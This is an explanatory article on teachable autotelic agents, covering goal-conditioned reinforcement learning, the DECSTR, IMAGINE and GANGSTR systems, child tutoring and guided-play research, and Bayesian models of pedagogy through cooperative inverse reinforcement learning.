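# Teachable autotelic agents: self-directed learners taught by a pedagogical partner

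## What a teachable autotelic agent is

An autotelic agent is a learning program, often controlling a real or simulated robot, that sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. *Autotelic* comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). A teachable autotelic agent also learns from a social partner, which may be a person or another program. The partner may describe what the agent has done, propose goals, or give demonstrations or instructions. The idea comes from developmental artificial intelligence, a field that draws on child psychology to build machines that acquire many skills over a long period.

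*Towards Teachable Autonomous Agents*, a 2021 preprint by Sigaud, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, first set out the proposal. The journal version, *Toward Teachable Autotelic Agents*, by Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2023), replaced "autonomous" with "autotelic" in the title. In education research, "teachable agent" has an older, different meaning. It refers to a software pupil that human students teach in order to learn the material themselves, such as the one in the classroom program Betty's Brain (*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, 2026).

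The proposal starts from a conflict between autonomy and usefulness. An agent that needs orders at every step hardly counts as intelligent, but one that decided everything itself, with no regard for its users' needs or for ethics, would most probably be useless to them and could be dangerous. Sigaud and colleagues resolve this conflict by requiring less than full autonomy. An autotelic agent chooses its goals, but outside signals can influence the choice, and the agent becomes useful "if we succeed in convincing it to achieve our goals".

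The case for teachable autotelic agents is partly practical and partly speculative. No designer can foresee everything the users of a household robot will want, and most users cannot program, so they would have to teach the robot roughly as they teach children. Existing methods are a long way from that. One robot-exploration system, for example, required its user to collect by hand pictures of the scenes the robot should aim for. The speculative motive comes from psychologists such as Lev Vygotsky and Jerome Bruner, who held that sophisticated intelligence develops only through interaction with other people. If that holds for machines too, an agent that learns alone will not develop such intelligence, however good its algorithm. The proposal presents this only as something that "might be the case".

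### The formal definition

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. In the standard form an engineer writes a reward function for one task. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, take that function out of the problem. What is left is a world without rewards: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change states and a distribution of starting states. The agent brings the rest:

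- a goal set G, which holds the goals it can represent;
- a sampling rule, which picks a goal g from G at the start of each episode;
- a goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g), which gives the probability of each action a in state s when the current goal is g;
- a success function R(s,g), which determines whether state s achieves goal g and supplies the reward.

Under this definition, a goal consists of a compact representation (such as a target position, an image or a sentence) and a test for whether the agent has achieved the goal. The test can be strict, as with exact block coordinates, or loose, as with "find a red object or a wooden one". The definition excludes simpler forms of machine curiosity, which reward an agent for novelty or surprise, because those agents don't represent goals.

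When R gives only a yes or a no, the aim of training has a simple form. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, write it as

J(π) = E_{g∼U(G)} [ P_π(g) ]

where P_π(g) is the probability that the policy reaches a state with R(s,g) = 1 within a fixed number of steps, and U(G) gives every goal in the set equal weight. So J is the agent's average success rate over everything it could try. The sampling rule does not appear in the formula. It affects the result all the same, because it determines what the agent practises, and with limited training time a poor choice of practice leaves much of G unlearned.

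Autotelic agents vary a good deal in how far their goals are their own. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers fixed the set of goals and wrote the success function in advance. More advanced agents learn those parts as well. Their survey includes a borderline case, the game-playing program Agent57, which picks at the start of each episode how to weigh the game's score against a bonus for exploring. Its designers never mention goals, but it qualifies if the weighting is treated as a goal and the mechanism that picks it is treated as part of the agent. The label therefore depends partly on what one counts as a goal and as part of the agent. Saying that an agent "judges for itself" may mean only that the success test runs inside the agent, regardless of who wrote it.

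### One learning episode

One example is DECSTR, a block-stacking agent that Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) present in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*. A simulated robot arm faces a red, a green and a blue block. Besides positions and velocities, the agent receives nine yes-or-no facts about the scene: for each of the three pairs of blocks, whether they are close together, and for each of the six ordered pairs, whether the first is above the second. Of the 512 combinations of these facts, 35 are physically possible. Those 35 configurations are the goals, but the agent can choose only among the ones it has already come across.

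The episode opens with the choice of a goal. DECSTR sorts its known goals into five buckets by date of discovery, since easy configurations tend to turn up early, and picks bucket i with probability

P_i = (1 − C_i)·|LP_i| / Σ_j (1 − C_j)·|LP_j|

C_i is the agent's recent success rate on the goals in bucket i, and LP_i, the learning progress, is the change in that rate since an earlier period. If the agent succeeds half the time on a bucket and has recently gained ten percentage points, the bucket's weight is 0.05. A bucket with a 95 per cent success rate and the same gain has a weight of 0.005, so the agent draws from it a tenth as often. Because the weight uses the absolute value of LP_i, the agent also returns to goals on which its performance is slipping.

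Suppose the agent chooses "red on top of green, blue apart". The goal is then a string of nine digits, with a one for "red and green close", a one for "red above green" and zeros elsewhere. The policy takes the scene and this string as input and sets the speed of the gripper and its fingers, repeating this until the episode ends. This time the arm lifts the red block and drops it beside the green one. The agent scores the attempt itself, using its success function to compare the final configuration with the goal. It gets no reward because "red above green" is still zero in the final configuration.

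The agent stores each step in its replay buffer, a memory of past experience from which training later draws batches. A failed episode would teach it little, so the agent stores the episode again under a goal it happened to achieve and scores it as a success at that goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced this technique, called hindsight relabelling, in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They give the example of a hockey shot that misses to the right but would have gone in had the net stood further to the right. They also tried the technique on a toy problem in which an agent must flip bits until they match a target string. A standard algorithm could handle strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 with it. For the block-stacker, the botched tower becomes a good example of "red close to green, blue apart". Training then adjusts the policy on a mixture of original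 and relabelled experience. If the episode ended in a configuration the agent had never met, that configuration joins the goal set.

Relabelling works only because the agent can evaluate R(s,g) for any goal, including goals it was not pursuing at the time. Whoever shapes the success function therefore also shapes what the agent learns from its old failures. In DECSTR, the designers chose the relations "close" and "above" because infants use them early, and this choice determined everything the agent could count as an achievement.

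### Three ways of learning, three kinds of agent

Education researchers distinguish direct instruction, in which a tutor sets a child's goals step by step, from free play, in which the child discovers things unaided. Guided play, or assisted discovery, falls between the two. The child explores, and the tutor steps in to make the exploration more fruitful. Sigaud and colleagues match each of these to a type of machine learner.

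| How children learn | Matching agent | Who sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Interactive reinforcement learner | The tutor |
| Free play | Autotelic agent | The agent |
| Guided play | Teachable autotelic agent | The agent, under a tutor's influence |

Interactive reinforcement learners take feedback, demonstrations or instructions from a person. They are teachable, but the person has to keep supplying tasks and watching progress, which becomes too much work when learning takes a long time. Unlike people, many of these systems learn from demonstrations by copying an expert's recorded actions directly into the learner's replay buffer, as if the learner had taken those actions itself. This assumes that the expert and learner have the same body and the same view of the scene, and every learner gets the same demonstrations regardless of what it already knows.

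Autotelic agents have the opposite problem. They can run indefinitely without supervision, but they are usually designed to learn alone, without regard for what a person might want from them. The teachable autotelic agent is meant to combine the strengths of both. The case for it rests partly on findings that children gain better skills from assisted discovery than from direct instruction. These findings are a reason to try the combination in machines, but they don't show that it will work there, because artificial agents have little in common with children.

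Models of inferential social learning add an ability that both kinds of agent lack. The teacher and learner each represent the other's beliefs and intentions, and use this to choose signals or interpret them. These models capture much of the subtlety of human teaching, but most of their learners are too simple to accumulate skills. Sigaud and colleagues want to combine the strengths of all three approaches in one agent.

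### The checklist

They listed three groups of properties such an agent would need. They took these from developmental psychology, above all from a 1976 study of a tutor helping young children build a wooden pyramid.

A teachable autotelic agent sets its own goals, moves on to new and harder ones without end, learns from few examples, combines simple skills into complex ones and uses language. It should also have social abilities: learning by watching, recognising when someone is trying to teach it, and being pragmatic, which means adapting how it interprets signals so that it and the teacher understand each other.

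A good tutor keeps the learner motivated, maintains a model of what the learner can do, and sets problems in the learner's zone of proximal development, the range of tasks it can do with help but not yet alone. A good tutor is also pedagogical, meaning that it adapts its demonstrations to get a point across rather than simply doing the task the shortest way.

The four properties in the last group describe how tutor and learner communicate. Each can do so socially (by speech, gaze or feedback) or through the task itself (by handling the blocks). The tutor teaches by telling or by showing. The learner shows what it knows by asking questions and reporting what it has understood, or by trying the task where the tutor can see.

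The authors then marked three agents that members of the group had built: IMAGINE, which learns goals from a partner's descriptions; DECSTR; and GANGSTR, a five-block stacker with a tutoring protocol called Help Me Explore, in which the partner suggests goals. All three lack six of the properties:

- recognising pedagogical signals
- learning by observation
- pragmatic learning
- pedagogical demonstrations by the tutor
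- teaching through the task
- social communication by the learner about what it has understood

Together, the agents covered most of what a child can do alone but little of what happens between a child and a teacher. Their language was also weak. IMAGINE and DECSTR handle simple template sentences, and the paper concedes that even an agent that combined every feature of the existing systems would fall short of real proficiency.

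The paper contradicts itself on one item, marking teaching through the task as missing from GANGSTR in the checklist but describing it as present in the text. The checklist fits the paper's definition better, since the partner in Help Me Explore proposes goals and never touches the blocks. The marks record the builders' judgement of whether a feature is present, not how well it works, so an agent could have more features marked and learn no faster.

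GANGSTR immediately pursues any goal its partner suggests. Sigaud and colleagues regard this as unrealistic. They want future agents to weigh a partner's goals against their own, with settings that would make some agents more teachable than others, as happens with children. Such an agent would model a child better, but it could also turn down a partner's suggestions, which would make it harder to steer.

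### What a partner can change

A partner's signals can act on different parts of the agent, with quite different consequences.

The deepest change is to the success function, the agent's test for whether it has achieved a goal. IMAGINE starts without one and learns it from its partner's sentences. When it hears "you grasped a red rose", it stores the sentence as a possible goal and treats the scene as an example of achieving that goal. Because the partner describes only some events, it determines which distinctions the agent learns to make. If the partner called pink roses red, the agent would reward itself for grasping a pink rose when its goal was a red one, and would keep doing so after the partner had gone.

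A partner can also change which goals are in the set, or how often the agent practises them, without changing the success function. In *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022), for example, the partner first proposes a configuration at the edge of what the GANGSTR agent has discovered, then one just beyond it. If the agent reaches the first but fails at the second, it remembers the pair and can rehearse it later without the partner. Success still means that the blocks match the target. The partner can also influence goals without sending a message. In DECSTR's training, it sets out some scenes with blocks already stacked, so the agent meets configurations it would have been slow to find and can then adopt them as goals.

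Finally, a partner can influence which goal the agent infers from a signal. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives an example with a green and a red block side by side and a blue one further away. The teacher wants the learner to put the blue block next to the green one. Moving the blue block to the green one achieves this but also puts it near the red one, so the learner cannot tell which of the two mattered. A pedagogical teacher avoids this ambiguity by moving the green block to the blue one, away from the red. The learner could already represent both goals and check whether each had been achieved, so the better demonstration only helps it pick the right one.

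Signals of the same form can differ in which of these they change. IMAGINE and DECSTR, for example, both receive descriptions. In IMAGINE, a description both adds a goal and trains the test for whether that goal has been reached. DECSTR receives descriptions after it has learned to arrange blocks and uses them to work out which configurations a sentence could describe, so its standard of success does not change.

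Some of these problems are harder to undo than others when redirecting the agent later. If the agent misreads an instruction, the partner can give a clearer one. If it has become good at the wrong goals, practice on the right ones should correct that. A faulty success function is worse, because the agent will record failures as successes and, through relabelling, train on them.

Language models have since made it possible for one program to do all of the partner's work. In LMA3, an agent that Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) built in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, a language model describes what the agent has achieved, suggests goals and supplies the success function for each goal. Language models can also be the learner. Gaven and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning on goals chosen for predicted learning progress. In *Is this machine playing?*,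 Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put off-the-shelf coding assistants on a simulated island with no task beyond being curious. The assistants set themselves challenges such as building towers and kept what they learned in text files.

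## Observations of children and their tutors

The checklist for teachable agents draws most on a small observational study that David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross published in 1976. Thirty children aged three, four and five worked one at a time with the same tutor to fit 21 wooden blocks together into a pyramid. Each child first played freely with the blocks for a short time. The tutor then let the child do as much of the work as possible. She gave spoken hints first and helped with her hands only when those failed, so the child's last success or failure determined how much help she gave next.

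The researchers sorted what the tutor did into six jobs. Three concerned the task: limiting the choices the child faced at once, pointing out important features, and demonstrating. The other three concerned motivation. Recruitment gets the child to adopt the tutor's goal instead of the child's own, direction maintenance keeps the child working towards that goal, and frustration control keeps a struggling child from giving up. Tutors have to do these three jobs only because children have goals of their own. GANGSTR doesn't need recruiting because it pursues any suggested goal at once, but an agent that weighed its partner's goals against its own would need recruiting.

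Coggle's *child psychology topic 4*, a set of student notes, gives second-hand figures by age. Three-year-olds made about 10 per cent of their constructions unaided, four-year-olds half and five-year-olds more than three quarters. The youngest children, who most needed help, also rejected 11 of the tutor's suggestions, while the older ones rejected almost none. Showing worked more often than telling at every age (40 per cent against 18 for the three-year-olds, 80 against 57 for the five-year-olds). This difference doesn't prove that showing is the better method, because the tutor decided when to use each and normally tried words first.

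The children imitated only those of the tutor's moves that they could already nearly make, and they had to recognise a correct solution before they could build one. Programs that load an expert's recorded actions into a learner's memory skip this recognition step. DECSTR has a similar step, since its success function can detect whether the blocks match a goal long before its policy can arrange them that way. But DECSTR's designers wrote that function, whereas the children had to work out what a correct pyramid looked like, with a tutor pointing out what mattered.

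The study had no comparison group, so it could describe good tutoring but not show that tutoring of this sort improved learning.

### Help at the edge of a child's ability

Vygotsky's zone of proximal development moves as the child learns, so a tutor has to keep changing the help and eventually withdraw it. Vygotsky also explained how this temporary help leaves a lasting skill. In his account, adults direct a child's attention, explain and suggest plans. Through internalization, the child gradually learns to produce this guidance without the adult, first by talking aloud to itself and later in silent inner speech. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) proposes applying this account to machines.

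Wood, Bruner and Ross did not cite Vygotsky. Hendrick recounts in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that educators connected their idea of scaffolding with his ideas after 1978, when a collection of his writings reached English readers. That same year, Wood published an experiment with Heather Wood and David Middleton that seemed to supply the missing proof that scaffolding worked. It tested contingent instruction, in which the teacher takes more control after the child fails and less after the child succeeds. The researchers split 32 children equally among four teaching methods. The contingent group did better than the others by 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, when a difference of even one would be large for a teaching method.

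Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) reported the first direct replication of the experiment in *What it takes to tutor*, more than forty years after the original. They rebuilt the wooden task, recruited 285 children at 26 locations and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The tutors followed the rule about as well as in 1978 (68.9 per cent of the time, against 70). Yet children who had received contingent instruction did no better when they later worked alone than those who had watched demonstrations, heard verbal instructions or received alternating minimal and maximal help.

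The three comparison groups performed much as they had in 1978. Only the original contingent group stood out. Its eight children had attempted the task far more often than their counterparts in the replication, and may have been keener. Smit suggested to Hendrick that attention was part of the problem, since many three-year-olds could not concentrate on the task long enough for finely adjusted help to matter. Wood suggested that young children's surroundings have changed, but this is hard to test.

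The null result counts against a rule for adjusting help from one move to the next. It leaves open whether learners gain most from goals just beyond their reach, which is the idea behind Help Me Explore. But anyone who justifies such a system by the zone of proximal development can no longer use the 1978 experiment as evidence.

### Guided play compared with free play and direct instruction

Sigaud and colleagues base part of their case for guided play on separate research that compares whole ways of teaching. *Can guidance during play enhance children's learning and development in educational contexts?* (Skene, O'Farrelly and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 39 studies of children aged one to eight. It counted an activity as guided play only if the child had some choice and an adult guided the activity with a learning goal in mind. It excluded studies in which the guidance came from other children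 or a computer.

Seventeen of the studies shared outcome measures, so the reviewers could pool their results. The table gives these as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. A positive value means the guided play group did better. Where the 95 per cent interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

| Outcome | Guided play against | Children | *g* | 95% interval |
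|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early maths skills | Direct instruction | 1,165 | 0.24 | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Shape knowledge | Direct instruction | 111 | 0.63 | 0.17 to 1.09 |
| Task switching | Direct instruction | 132 | 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.74 |
| Spatial and maths vocabulary | Free play | 137 | 0.93 | 0.10 to 1.75 |
| Spatial and maths vocabulary | Direct instruction | 1,214 | −0.17 | −1.09 to 0.75 |
| Early literacy | Direct instruction | 233 | 0.28 | −0.22 to 0.79 |
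| Expressive vocabulary | Direct instruction | 628 | 0.21 | −0.04 to 0.46 |
| Receptive vocabulary | Direct instruction | 1,564 | −0.06 | −0.16 to 0.04 |
| Behaviour regulation | Direct instruction | 1,413 | −0.03 | −0.13 to 0.08 |
| Inhibitory control | Direct instruction | 145 | −0.06 | −0.39 to 0.27 |
| Prosocial behaviour | Direct instruction | 38 | 1.25 | −1.51 to 4.01 |
| Social competence | Direct instruction | 214 | 0.06 | −0.21 to 0.33 |

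Guided play did clearly better on four of the twelve comparisons. For receptive vocabulary and behaviour regulation, the samples were large enough to make more than a small advantage unlikely. According to *Uneven development of spatial cognitive subskills in primary school children* (2026), four- and five-year-olds who learned shapes through guided play were still ahead a week later.

Skene and colleagues pooled the main outcomes of studies that measured different things. Guided play outperformed free play with an effect size of 0.68, but its advantage over direct instruction was only 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. For agent design, this supports giving a self-directed learner a teacher more strongly than giving a closely taught learner more freedom.

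Even the better-supported half should be discounted somewhat. The reviewers rated 38 of the 39 studies at high risk of bias and found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The average advantage was 0.41 in studies with fewer than 50 children and 0.08 in larger ones. Part of that gap may arise because the larger studies often tested a whole curriculum, of which guided play was only one part. But the studies that compared guided play with free play were mostly small, so the 0.68 is probably too high.

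The label "guided play" also covers very different activities. In one study the children could choose whether to enter the sandpit, while in another they had pictures of what to build. Studies of maths, where the gains were clearest, tended to give children the least choice, so some of the apparent benefit may come from the instruction in guided play.

### What children infer from a teacher's silence

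Teaching can also reduce what a child goes on to discover alone, and the way children recognise teaching helps explain why. Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed that humans have a system for recognising it, which they called natural pedagogy. Adults show that they are teaching with ostensive cues, such as making eye contact, using the child's name, or looking from the child to the object and back. Infants are sensitive to these cues. Children are more likely to learn what an adult shows them, and to apply it in new situations, when the adult is clearly teaching.

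Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, studied what children conclude about the things a teacher does not show. They built a toy out of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played notes and a pair of tubes held a mirror that reversed the viewer's face. In the first experiment, the experimenter introduced the toy to 85 preschoolers aged four to six in one of four ways. She gave one group a lesson, saying "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and pulling the squeaking tube twice. A second group saw the same lesson, but she broke off and said she had to go and write something down. For a third group, she pretended to have just found the toy and to have set off the squeak by accident. The last group saw no function. She then gave every child the same invitation to play and work out how the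 toy worked.

In the second experiment, 64 preschoolers either received the lesson directly, overheard it, or watched an adult squeak the toy for her own amusement.

| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | | | |
| A lesson | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| A lesson that broke off | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
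| An apparent accident | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No function | 6.15 | n/a | 1.15 |
| *Experiment 2* | | | |
| A lesson | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
| A lesson to another child | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| A lesson to the child's parent | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
| An adult amusing herself | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

Children who had the lesson explored less and found fewer of the other functions. Shorter play does not explain this, because in the first experiment the taught children tried fewer kinds of action even within the first minute, and in the second the groups did not differ reliably in how long they played.

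The children's behaviour makes sense as an inference. An adult who knows the toy and wants to explain it would show everything it does, so if she shows the squeak and stops, it probably does nothing else. Her stopping is much weaker evidence of this if she broke off early, because she might have shown more, and it is no evidence if she has only just found the toy. Bonawitz and colleagues derived these predictions from a Bayesian model in which the learner assumes that a helpful teacher chose the evidence.

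The model also predicts the results for overheard lessons. A teacher fits her lesson to what her pupil knows, so a child can treat a lesson to another child as if it were meant for both of them, whereas a lesson to an adult may leave out things the adult already knows. The researchers could not rule out another explanation, that the children may have paid less attention when the pupil was their own parent. However, the children were just as likely to learn about the squeak in either case, which counts against this explanation.

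Ostensive cues, such as direct address, were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to reduce exploration. Children went on exploring when the experimenter spoke directly to them but broke off the lesson, and they explored less when they overheard her teaching someone else. This does not refute Csibra and Gergely, whose claims concern infants. By preschool age, children may have learned that lessons can come without these cues.

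The experiments do not show that teaching is a bad idea, because the researchers deliberately hid three of the four functions, and a teacher with enough time would have demonstrated them all. But even a teacher who knew all four could not know what else a child might find. One remedy the researchers suggest is to let the learner explore first and teach afterwards. DECSTR's training happens to follow that order.

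*Early environments and exploration in the preschool years* (2024) draws a distinction that helps reconcile these results with the research on guided play. In "directed play", an adult supplies one piece of information and leaves the child to explore alone, as the experimenter did with the pipe toy. In guided play, the adult stays and keeps responding, and can ask what else the toy does, which removes the suggestion that the lesson was complete.

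Older children can also protect themselves against incomplete lessons. In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teach someone one function of a toy. For some children the toy had only that function, and for others it had three more. The children rated the puppet lower when it had left functions out. When the same puppet then showed them one function of a new toy, those who had seen it leave functions out explored the new toy more widely, to make up for what it might have omitted.

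Gweon and Asaba (2018) report in *Order Matters* that six- and seven-year-olds could tell a teacher who gave complete information from one who left something out, whichever they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds could do so only if they saw the fully informative teacher first, which gave them a standard for judging the other. A learner therefore needs both to infer meaning from what a teacher omits and to keep track of which teachers' omissions it can trust.

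### Applying the findings to machines

The children in these studies could already work out what an adult intended, an ability that IMAGINE, DECSTR and GANGSTR lack. A signal that helps a child may therefore not help these agents. Methods that don't depend on that ability, such as letting the agent explore freely before teaching begins, are still worth trying.

With the pipe toy, an agent of this kind would infer nothing from its partner's silence about the light, the music and the mirror. It might still neglect them if it took its goals from the partner's descriptions and the partner mentioned only the squeak. A child who sees the teacher called away goes back to exploring, but the agent would carry on as before until the partner described another function or the agent generated that goal itself.

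Giving an agent a child's ability to reason about a teacher's choices could help it learn more from each demonstration. But like a child, the agent might also stop looking for anything the teacher had not mentioned.

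## Mathematical models of teaching and of learning from a teacher

Children who stop exploring a toy after a lesson are treating the teacher's choice of what to show as evidence. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) models this reasoning with two equations, one for the teacher and one for the learner. Later models of teaching by demonstration and of robots that learn from people build on these equations.

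### The two equations

The learner has to identify a hypothesis h, such as the goal the teacher has in mind, from data d, such as a demonstration. The teacher knows h and chooses d. The more a demonstration would make the learner believe the right hypothesis, the more likely the teacher is to choose it:

P_teacher(d|h) ∝ P_learner(h|d)^α

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the available demonstrations gives probabilities. The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher favours the best demonstration. At α = 0 she picks at random among the valid ones, like a naive teacher, and as α grows she increasingly picks only the most informative. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so she is twice as likely to give a demonstration that would leave the learner twice as sure of h. Always choosing the best demonstration relies on the teacher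 knowing exactly how the learner reasons, so spreading her choices over several good ones is safer if her model of the learner is slightly wrong.

The learner applies Bayes' theorem, with the teacher's choice probabilities as the likelihood and P(h) as its prior belief in each hypothesis:

P_learner(h|d) = P_teacher(d|h)·P(h) / Σ_h′ P_teacher(d|h′)·P(h′)

Ordinary models of learning assume that examples come from a process with no purpose, such as a random draw from everything that fits the concept. Here the likelihood describes a teacher choosing examples to help the learner, so what the teacher leaves out is also evidence, as it was with the pipe toy.

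Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a guess about how the teacher chooses, work out what the learner would believe, use that to recompute the teacher's choices, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The model describes where this reasoning ends up. Shafto and colleagues do not claim that people go through these rounds in their heads, and people may reach the same result by a shortcut.

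In one of their games, the teacher thinks of a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it. A learner who assumes the points are random needs six particular points, two inside and four just outside, to be certain of the rectangle. But a learner who expects help can make a strong inference from two points inside, because a helpful teacher would put them in opposite corners.

### A worked example

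Take the three blocks from the earlier example, with green and red side by side and blue further away. The teacher now has one of two goals in mind, and the learner considers them equally likely:

- goal A: blue next to green
- goal B: all three blocks together

The teacher can give one of two demonstrations. In demonstration 1, she slides the blue block up to the other two, which achieves both goals. In demonstration 2, she slides the green block to the blue one and leaves the red one behind, which achieves only goal A.

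A literal learner checks only which goals a demonstration fits. After demonstration 2, it is certain that the goal is A. After demonstration 1, it gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each.

A teacher who wants to convey A to this learner compares how strongly the learner would believe A after demonstration 1 (1/2) and after demonstration 2 (1). With α = 1, she gives demonstration 1 with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3 and demonstration 2 with probability 2/3. To convey B, she always uses demonstration 1.

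A pragmatic learner takes this into account. When it sees demonstration 1, it gives A a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4, because a teacher who meant A would probably have used demonstration 2. If the teacher anticipates that, she uses demonstration 1 for A even less often, and the learner can adjust again.

| Round | How often the teacher uses demonstration 1 for A | Learner's probability of A after demonstration 1 |
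|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | n/a | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 1/8 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 |

In the limit, the teacher and learner take demonstration 1 to mean B and demonstration 2 to mean A, even though demonstration 1 still achieves A. Shafto and colleagues would start here from a teacher who picks at random among valid demonstrations. The learner's probability that the goal is A after seeing demonstration 1 then runs 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and approaches the same limit.

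The starting point matters more when the equations have several solutions. If A has a prior probability of 0.7, there are two solutions. In one, the teacher never uses demonstration 1 for A, so the learner rules A out on seeing it. In the other, she uses it for A 2/7 of the time, so the learner gives A a probability of 0.4 on seeing it. Both are self-consistent, so teacher and learner need a way to settle on the same one. Shafto and colleagues fix the starting distribution, which here leads to the 2/7 solution. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) avoids this circularity by training a student on examples from a starting distribution, then optimising the teacher for that fixed student.

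### The cost of wrongly expecting help

Now suppose that when the teacher means A, she picks a demonstration at random instead of choosing the more helpful one. She then uses demonstration 1 for A half the time, so with equal priors the correct probability of A after seeing it is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. The literal learner's 1/2 is too high because it ignores that demonstration 1 is the only way to convey B. One round of pragmatic reasoning gives 1/4, which is closer. Further rounds move away from the correct value, and in the limit the learner rules out A, which is correct one time in three after this demonstration. The learner cannot recover by ordinary Bayesian updating, since a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence follows.

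How much this matters depends on how the learner uses its beliefs. The table gives the share of correct guesses if, after demonstration 1, the literal learner tosses a coin and the pragmatic learner, at the limit, always guesses B.

| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher picks at random for A | 62.5% | 75% |
| Teacher always uses demonstration 2 for A | 75% | 100% |

The pragmatic learner does better even with the random teacher, because B is the better guess after demonstration 1, but the learner is too confident in B. When A has a prior of 0.7, this overconfidence also leads to a worse guess. With a random teacher, A should have a probability of 0.54 after demonstration 1, but the pragmatic learner gives it 0.4 and chooses B.

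A learner can allow for both kinds of teacher. If it starts with equal priors and thinks that half of all teachers pick at random and half always use demonstration 2 for A, it gives A a probability of 1/5 after seeing demonstration 1. Shafto and colleagues suggest that a learner could also estimate α for each teacher from the examples that teacher gives. The six- and seven-year-olds who explored more widely after a puppet had left functions out were doing something similar. Real teachers vary in how well they fit models of this kind. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a Bayes-optimal teacher best explained most language models' choices, while the results for people were more mixed.

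### Showing and doing

To use the equations for a robot, one has to say how likely each sequence of actions is under each goal. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, take this from the theory of planning. An agent that is simply doing a task, with no thought for an audience, chooses action a in state s with probability

P_doing(a|s,R) ∝ exp(Q*(s,a)/λ)

R is the reward function, and Q*(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The parameter λ determines how often the agent strays from the best action. Multiplying the action probabilities along a path j gives P_doing(j|R). An observer who assumes that the agent is only doing the task can apply Bayes' theorem to get P_observing(R|j), the probability of each reward function given the path. Inferring rewards from behaviour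 is called inverse reinforcement learning.

An agent that is showing the task chooses its path for the effect on that observer:

P_showing(j|R) ∝ P_observing(R|j)^α

This is one round of the earlier reasoning, with whole paths in place of single examples. Suppose a grid is two squares high and three wide, with the agent at the bottom left, goal A at the top right and goal B at the bottom right. An efficient agent heading for A can start by going right or up, while one heading for B can only go right. If the agent heading for A chooses evenly between the two, a first step to the right gives A a probability of 1/3, and a first step up makes A certain. When α = 1, an agent trying to show that its goal is A therefore starts by going up three times in four, although going right would be just as quick.

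When the penalty for extra steps is small, the model also produces paths that no efficient agent would take, such as loops that repeat an informative move. In another of Ho and colleagues' tasks, the agent crosses a grid of coloured tiles to reach a prize. Each of three colours is either safe or loses the agent two points. The shortest safe route may reveal almost nothing about the colours, so the model favours detours that cross every safe colour. Ho and colleagues trained a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on both kinds of path. It recovered the rewards better from the showing paths, even though it assumes that every demonstrator is merely doing the task. A better teacher can therefore help even a literal learner, as in the left-hand column of the table of guesses.

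The later *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) models a demonstrator who has two kinds of goal at once. A father teaching his daughter to tie her shoes, for example, wants the shoes tied (an instrumental goal) and wants her to learn how (a belief-directed goal). The framework also explains how actions can communicate even though they lack the conventional meanings that speakers and listeners build on. An observer can infer what goal an action would efficiently achieve, and the demonstrator can plan around that inference.

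For example, an adult turns on a light with his head while his hands are free. A literal observer concludes that the adult has chosen badly or, less probably, that using the head is best. A pragmatic observer can also suppose that he is trying to convey that the head is the right tool, which makes copying him sensible. If his hands are full, he has no other way to turn on the light, and the observer learns mainly that the light is worth turning on. The model uses these inferences to reproduce the general pattern of results from earlier experiments on imitation in young children. It does not yet cover a demonstrator who is unsure how the observer reasons.

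### When the person wants help with a task

The teacher in Shafto and colleagues' model aims only to be understood, whereas someone working with a robot usually wants a job done and teaches only as far as that helps. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a two-player game. A fixed parameter θ determines what the person wants. She observes θ and the robot does not, though both know the prior distribution over its values. At each step both act and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's. Because the robot's reward is the person's, it learns what she wants without coming to want it for itself. For example, a robot that watches her make coffee each morning should learn to make it for her.

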